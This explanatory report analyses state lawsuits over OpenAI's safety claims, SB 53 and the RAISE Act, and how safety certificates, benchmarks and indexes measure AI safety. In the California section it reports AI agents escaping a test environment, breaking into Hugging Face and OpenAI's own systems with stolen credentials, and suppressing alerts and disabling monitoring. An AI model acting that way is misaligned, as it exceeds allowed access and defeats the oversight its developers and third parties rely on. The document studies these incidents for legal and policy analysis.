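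The same warning probably would not protect OpenAI from a charge of deception over a claim aimed at families. A parent who sees a post about teenage safety has no reason to look for a technical report, and under the FTC's rule, accurate text elsewhere may not correct a misleading headline. The warning could protect OpenAI if the customer were a company whose security staff read the system card before it bought access to a model, because the company would have known about the risk when it signed the contract.

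ChatGPT has long displayed a short notice that it can make mistakes. The notice is much easier to find than a technical report, and it helps OpenAI against the charge that its farming and business advertisements hid ChatGPT's unreliability. It helps less against the claims about teenagers, because someone who reads that a chatbot can make mistakes will think of a wrong date or a bad sum rather than a conversation that encourages self-harm.

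An admission by OpenAI's researchers in a technical report can thus hurt the company in two ways. It proves that the company knew of a risk, and it does not correct the impression left by the advertisement, because whether the company misled customers depends on what they were likely to see. A company can avoid this problem by putting the important warning in the advertisement or on the sign-up page as well as in the report.

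### What OpenAI told the public about testing

California's case is about experiments that customers never saw. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to KQED, the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Agents running on the models reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. California says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

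The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls this attack "entirely foreseeable". Its introduction summarises OpenAI's earlier assurances about testing and contrasts them with what the state says happened.

| What OpenAI told the public, in California's summary | What California alleges |
|---|---|
| It kept experiments under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out and were misusing other organisations' resources |
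| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and broke its own internal policies |

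The summary in the introduction is strong enough to count as a set of factual claims, but the court will judge OpenAI's own words, so their exact wording will matter a great deal. "We monitor our models" could be true even if the company missed one attack, while "We monitor every test constantly" would be false if nobody was watching when agents got out. Promising that a test environment is secure is also different from saying that the company designed it to be secure.

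California has persuasive evidence on oversight. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. If OpenAI had been watching its agents constantly, it should have known first. California argues that talk of "rogue" AI distracts from ordinary failures to secure and monitor a test, and its complaint doesn't depend on the agents being malicious or beyond anyone's control.

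### More than 80 losses of control

California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government systems that hold health records. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

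The figure of 80 is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what counted as a loss of control. California's phrase "loss of control" could cover anything from an agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page to one that attacked a hospital. Eighty incidents in a few hundred tests would suggest that OpenAI could barely contain its models, while the same number in several million would suggest that containment usually worked, though a single serious failure could still do great harm.

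The count is also better evidence about containment than about monitoring. If OpenAI's staff noticed 78 of 80 escapes within minutes and shut the agents down, the company would seem to have kept its promise of close monitoring fairly well, but not its promise of a secure environment. If staff found most of the escapes weeks later by searching old records, it would seem to have kept neither promise well. California could settle much of this question with a table showing when each incident began and when OpenAI noticed it. The state complains that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and says the company answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

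*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's evidence about monitoring includes two of OpenAI's own publications. In the first, from early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the second, published about a month later, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came after the July attack, so they can't prove that OpenAI knew about those particular weaknesses when it gave its earlier assurances, but they would be strong evidence against any similar assurance it gives now.

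### California's two legal grounds

California relies first on its unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and misleading advertising. To prove deception, a state enforcer must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but it doesn't have to find a customer who believed the statement and lost money. A court could also find that OpenAI's testing was an unfair practice, even if everything the company said about it was true.

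The other ground is public nuisance, the rule against activities that unreasonably harm a whole community. The traditional example is a factory that poisons the air. California courts have also applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. California argues that insecure experiments threaten anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against them. This argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having said anything false either. Under the two laws, the state is asking for civil penalties, the profits from the practices it objects to, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

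California's charge of deception has a weakness that Florida's doesn't. ChatGPT subscribers get the released product, and California itself says that OpenAI uses safeguards in its public models and removes them for experiments. A customer can therefore get the product as advertised even if a separate experiment goes badly wrong. Hugging Face was harmed by the attack, but not because it had relied on OpenAI's statements about its test environments when buying a ChatGPT subscription.

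California's best reply is probably to point to the alleged break-in at OpenAI itself. A business that stores confidential files with OpenAI has good reason to care whether experimental agents can gain control of OpenAI's systems. For that customer, a statement about containment is also a statement about the security of the service. The complaint would be stronger on this point with evidence that customers asked for or received such assurances before signing contracts. Investors and regulators might care even more about the statements, but consumer law protects them less directly.

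### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls, reminders to take a break and model behaviour adapted to a user's age. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger guardrails and more controls for parents.

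The new protections are relevant to what a court should order now, since there is little point in ordering OpenAI to build something it has already built. They are less relevant to penalties for earlier statements, because improving a product doesn't show that earlier claims about it were true. OpenAI also needs evidence for its reply, since "industry-leading" is a comparison and the company added that many other products lack such protections.

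The point about perfection is fair, because people call cars and medicines safe without meaning that nobody is ever harmed. With enough users, even a rare failure will produce terrible stories. If 50 million teenagers used a chatbot each week and one in a million got a dangerous answer, there would be 50 dangerous answers a week, or about 2,600 a year. A list of tragedies can't show whether the real rate is one in a million or one in a thousand, and the states need to know the rate to judge how misleading "safe" was.

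OpenAI is in a much better position than the states to measure the rate of dangerous answers to teenagers. It has the conversations, or at least a large sample of them, and it knows which settings each user had. If the rate is very low, publishing it and the method would be a better defence than saying that nothing is perfect.

OpenAI responded that California's suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. The complaint about being singled out has some force, because Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests, and Anthropic took about three months to notice. If the whole industry has trouble containing its models,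 a rule for every developer would do more good than an order against OpenAI alone.

However, comparing OpenAI with its rivals doesn't rebut the charge of deception. A company that says it has a problem under control can't defend that statement by showing that its rivals don't have it under control either. The comparison might even hurt OpenAI, because if it knew containment was an unsolved problem, it had good reason not to promise it.

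### Do lawsuits make companies say less?

These cases could discourage companies from being open about risks, because much of the evidence comes from what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Florida uses the GPT-4 technical report and OpenAI's admission that an update to GPT-4o had made its answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". California uses the October report on disabled monitoring. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, introduced her case to the public by quoting Altman's recent remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. The remark was blunt, but more honest about the trade-off than most advertising. A cautious lawyer who read these complaints might advise a company to publish shorter system cards and have its chief executive avoid interviews.

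The potential penalties make such advice more likely. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the maximum depends on how a court counts violations. It would be $120,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, if the court counted a dozen advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted each of a million users in Florida. A company that can't predict how a court will count has a strong reason to avoid statements that might later be ruled false.

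Saying less about safety also carries legal risk, though. Florida is also suing OpenAI for failing to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers, and an omission can be deceptive under consumer law. Deleting its warnings would make a company easier to defend against fraud claims but harder to defend against claims that it failed to warn users. The law may also require it to publish some information. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

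The effect therefore probably depends on the kind of statement. Liability gives a company good reason to drop broad reassurance from its advertising, and the public would lose little if it did. The reasons to cut technical warnings are weaker and more mixed. The worst outcome would be for companies to retreat from statistics to slogans, which they will do if courts treat slogans as harmless puffery and punish every honest error in a statistic. A slogan such as "Safety is core to our mission" is hard to attack in court because it promises so little. A statistic such as "our teen settings blocked 92% of dangerous answers in this test" is useful to parents but easy to attack.

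Courts can reduce this danger by asking whether a company's claim was reasonable given the evidence it had, and by giving credit for warnings that customers were likely to see. They could also distinguish a company that published a risk and told customers about it from one that published it only where customers wouldn't look, since both knew about the risk but only the second left its customers with the wrong impression.

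There is little sign so far that the suits have silenced OpenAI. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks after Florida sued, and while several states were investigating it, it published the October and November findings that California now cites. But public attention after the attack would have made silence damaging, and the California suit is too recent to have had much visible effect. Researchers could compare system cards from before and after November 2026 by counting the failed tests reported in each and how often sample sizes are given. They could also check whether advertisements for the same models became vaguer.

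### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on whether any of these statements was deceptive. The first rulings will probably be on requests by OpenAI to dismiss the cases. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the state's account of the facts is true and decides whether OpenAI's conduct would then be illegal. OpenAI could argue in such a request that a statement is puffery, and a judge could agree without hearing evidence about how safe ChatGPT is.

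The ten states are suing, each under its own laws, so the outcomes may differ. A Florida court could decide that "safe by default" is a factual claim while an Iowa court dismisses a vaguer statement as opinion. California could lose its deception claim and still win an order forcing OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. As the FTC's cases show, a settlement could also end any of the suits before a judge decides what a developer has to prove when it calls a chatbot safe.

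## Laws, grades and certificates written for AI safety claims

The states suing OpenAI rely mainly on consumer, product and nuisance laws that apply to any business. California and New York have also passed laws that directly address what AI developers say about safety, but these laws cover only very large dangers. Developers cite certificates, benchmark grades and rankings as evidence that they or their models are safe. Most of this evidence is genuine, but it often measures something other than what a customer wants to know.

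### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains two clauses about what these companies may say:

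- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it has implemented and followed its own safety framework.

The word "catastrophic" excludes most AI advertising. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Venice's refusal rate, xAI's promise of truth and OpenAI's statement about keeping teenagers safe don't concern such disasters. Venice's model is also far too small to count as a frontier model.

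Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment is a much better fit. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into real systems. If a court decided that "very low" had been wrong all along, Anthropic could rely on an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, arguing that it hadn't yet found the incidents. The state could reply that the statement wasn't reasonable because a careful company would have checked its records sooner.

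This exception makes SB 53 more lenient than the FTC's rules, under which an honest mistake can still be deceptive. The two standards may be similar in practice, because a company without evidence would struggle to show that its statement was reasonable. SB 53 is broader in that its clauses don't mention customers or purchases, so they could cover a statement about laboratory testing that no buyer read.

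The law also requires public documents that anyone can compare with a company's statements. A large developer must publish its framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

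The penalties are small. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum of $1 million per violation for large developers, depending on severity, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although the first clause applies to them too. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill.

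Prosecutors may therefore prefer older laws. The caption of California's November complaint against OpenAI cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. At that rate, 200 violations by each would total $1 million, the largest single penalty under SB 53.

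### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed a less strict version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says its ban on false or misleading statements covers all frontier developers.

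| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general |

New York's original maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, ten times the amended ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended law still punishes repeat violations more heavily than California's, which could matter for a slogan a company uses at every launch.

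New York also excludes some dangers from its definition of catastrophic risk. According to Davis Polk, one exclusion covers a model's output of information that is otherwise publicly accessible. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its model poses little "catastrophic risk" in the legal sense, even if the model is very good at finding published research on dangerous viruses. An ordinary reader wouldn't know about the exclusion, so a careful company would mention it.

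The California law may change too, since OpenAI called for amendments to it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. In Fortune (2026), the critic Kimura objected that the added staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers and create a "moat" around established companies. A year earlier, OpenAI had told California's governor that smaller companies shouldn't carry burdens designed for large ones. Both may be right about the cost, but the danger from an uncontained model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

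### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating its own safety framework and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides. The group made its accusation publicly but is not known to have filed a formal complaint.

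GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

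OpenAI had anticipated the dispute in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it admitted that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating is enough by itself. The company promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

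Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed a good reason to think that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. But the card also describes the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and reports that a US government laboratory saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Supporting OpenAI's conclusion, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multistage attacks.

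OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have applied them. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it acknowledges in the card that this happened after the fact and could not prevent harm.

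SB 53 treats breaking a framework and misdescribing compliance with it as separate violations, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still owe one for failing to comply. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy. Whether the note in the system card changed the framework or only explained it might also matter, because a material change has to appear in a modified framework with a justification, while an explanation does not.

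No court has ruled on the allegation. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex was publicly known by early December 2026.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called SB 53 a low floor, because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and describe it honestly. The company can also write the plan vaguely, which makes it harder to violate. If courts held companies to every reasonable meaning of their plans, as advertising law does with sales claims, companies would have good reason to write clearly.

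### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard under which an auditor certified Anthropic, covers a company's management system for AI. A company seeking a certificate first decides which products and activities the certificate will cover. It then assesses its risks, lists which of the standard's controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. The auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

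The standard sets no maximum rate of jailbreaks, false answers or needless refusals. Suppose a company's procedure requires a senior manager to review any model with an attack success rate above 20%. If 35% of test attacks succeed against a model, and the manager reviews it and approves its release to customers, the auditor can correctly record that the company followed its procedure.

A company can advertise that its management system is certified, but "certified safe AI" would be misleading. Buyers should ask for the certificate's scope, because it may not cover the product they want. An existing certificate can also cover a new model that the auditor never tested.

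The company pays the auditor, as it does for a financial audit. An auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient, though accreditation bodies supervise auditors and can withdraw their approval.

### How AILuminate turns answers into grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests a model's answers rather than a company's procedures. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the benchmark began with more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues call it the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind in *AILuminate* (2025). The benchmark can test a bare model or a complete system with guardrails, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, so a seller needs to specify which one earned the grade.

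Software judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the violation rate is the share of answers that do. MLCommons compares this rate with that of reference models. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the reference models as among the safest accessible models with fewer than 15 billion weights. The table shows the version 1.0 grade boundaries and what they would mean if the reference rate were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

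| Grade | Violation rate | With a 2% reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Each grade covers a wide range. In this example, a developer could cut its model's violation rate from 2.9% to 1.1%, removing more than 60% of the bad answers, and the model would still be graded "Good". Most grades also depend on the reference models. If MLCommons chose safer reference models with a rate of 0.6%, the improved model would have 1.8 times as many violations as the reference and drop to "Fair" without having changed.

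The grade depends only on violations, so a model that refused every prompt would be rated "Excellent". A buyer therefore also needs to know the model's over-refusal rate.

MLCommons restricts how companies may advertise their benchmark results. A vendor may link to an official published result or state the overall grade. If it states the grade, it must also name the language, the full benchmark, its version and the system tested, and give the date it looked up the result. These rules would prevent several of the mistakes in the FTC's cases. A company couldn't easily use one model's grade to sell another, in the way that Workado used its accuracy on one kind of text to sell its product for other kinds. But the rules don't require vendors to state the violation rate, which would be more informative than the grade.

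MLCommons depends on support from its members, which include large developers whose models it tests. These developers share an interest in a test that makes the industry look respectable, but they also compete, so each has a reason to object if the rules favour another. MLCommons tells buyers not to rely on AILuminate alone, and to examine vendors' claims and qualified outside assessments too.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

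The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than models. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. According to Axios, they relied largely on public documents and reporting, and five of the companies also completed a survey. The table shows some of the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
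|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic came first overall with a C+, though the reviewers gave it a D+ for its preparations against AI escaping human control. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that it ranked first for safety, but many readers would take that to mean its safety was excellent, so an honest advertisement would also give the grade.

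The index heavily rewards openness. Information sharing has more indicators than any other area and was Anthropic's highest-scoring area. Publishing test results is valuable, but a company can openly describe a dangerous model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

Small changes in a company's score between editions mean little. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, after the institute had changed the indicators. If the score averages the seven reviewers' grades, one reviewer grading a third of a grade higher would have raised it by about 0.05, more than twice the actual change. One generous reviewer is less likely to explain OpenAI's rise from 2.10 to 2.28, but the new indicators could explain some of it.

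Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about the finished product, which may be much safer than the bare model, but a weaker excuse for the overall grade, since a developer of downloadable models can still publish a safety framework and test for dangerous abilities. Alibaba also releases downloadable models and also ignored the survey, but it avoided an F.

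Donors fund the institute, so the companies it grades don't pay for their grades. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI, and xAI's F suggests that the gift did not influence its grade. But the institute does have a cause, and several of its reviewers share its fears about advanced AI. Their judgment is therefore more useful on points that readers can check against a public document than on those that depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

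### When a safety score measures general ability

A developer can also advertise its score on a safety benchmark, though Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many such scores mostly track general capability.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put all the tests on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of the tests along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is this combination:

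capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral, scored 4.85, while a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always had the better safety score, and 0% means there was no overall tendency either way. They counted anything below 40% as low.

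| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching stated confidence to actual accuracy | 20.1% |

A developer could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score, like its MT-Bench score, just by training a larger model. The gain would be weak evidence about other dangers. Scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, where less knowledge counts as safer, had a correlation of −87.5% with capability. A company that published only its TruthfulQA result could make nearly any more capable model look safer, although it would probably also know more about weapons.

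Calibration results depend heavily on the choice of measure. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is as well calibrated as one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Yet on the Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, the first gets 0.24 and the second gets 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the RMS measure in the table.

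Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence of safety. The questions in that part contain enough information to give the right answer, so they mostly test reading comprehension, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators had presented these questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, which do test for bias.

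The numbers are imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 64% to 92% for ETHICS and −12% to 61% for CrowS-Pairs. Several models came from the same families, which weakens the evidence further. The study is good evidence that ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores mostly tracked ability in 2024, but its estimate for CrowS-Pairs is too uncertain to pin down, and all of the models are now old.

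An improvement in a safety score can still be useful when the score correlates highly with capability. Someone who asks a medical question benefits from a more accurate answer whether the accuracy came from safety research or a larger model. Advertising the improvement becomes misleading when it implies that the company has reduced danger in general, or has done more for safety than competitors with equally capable models. A fairer approach would compare the safety scores of models with similar capability.

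### Newer work on the same problem

Nobody is known to have repeated the whole analysis on 2026 models, but later work has tested parts of it. In 2025, a team that included Ren released MASK, the honesty test that xAI reported for Grok 4.1. MASK compares a model only with its own statements, so it doesn't treat ignorance as dishonesty. The team found that larger models knew more of the facts but were not more honest, which supports the earlier warning about using TruthfulQA to measure honesty.

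Evidence from 2026 also fits the finding that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't simply rise with ability. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, attacks succeeded far more often against Gemini 3 Pro than against Claude Opus 4.5, though both were among the most capable models of their generation. The difference probably comes more from each developer's safety work than from its model's capability. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence of safety work than a high TruthfulQA score, if the seller tested with strong attacks.

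Reed Smith summarises a framework from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, under which evidence for a claim should fit the intended use rather than be a general leaderboard score. The framework doesn't test Ren and colleagues' results, but it leads to similar advice. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to hospitals as truthful should compare it with equally capable rivals on the questions that hospital staff ask.
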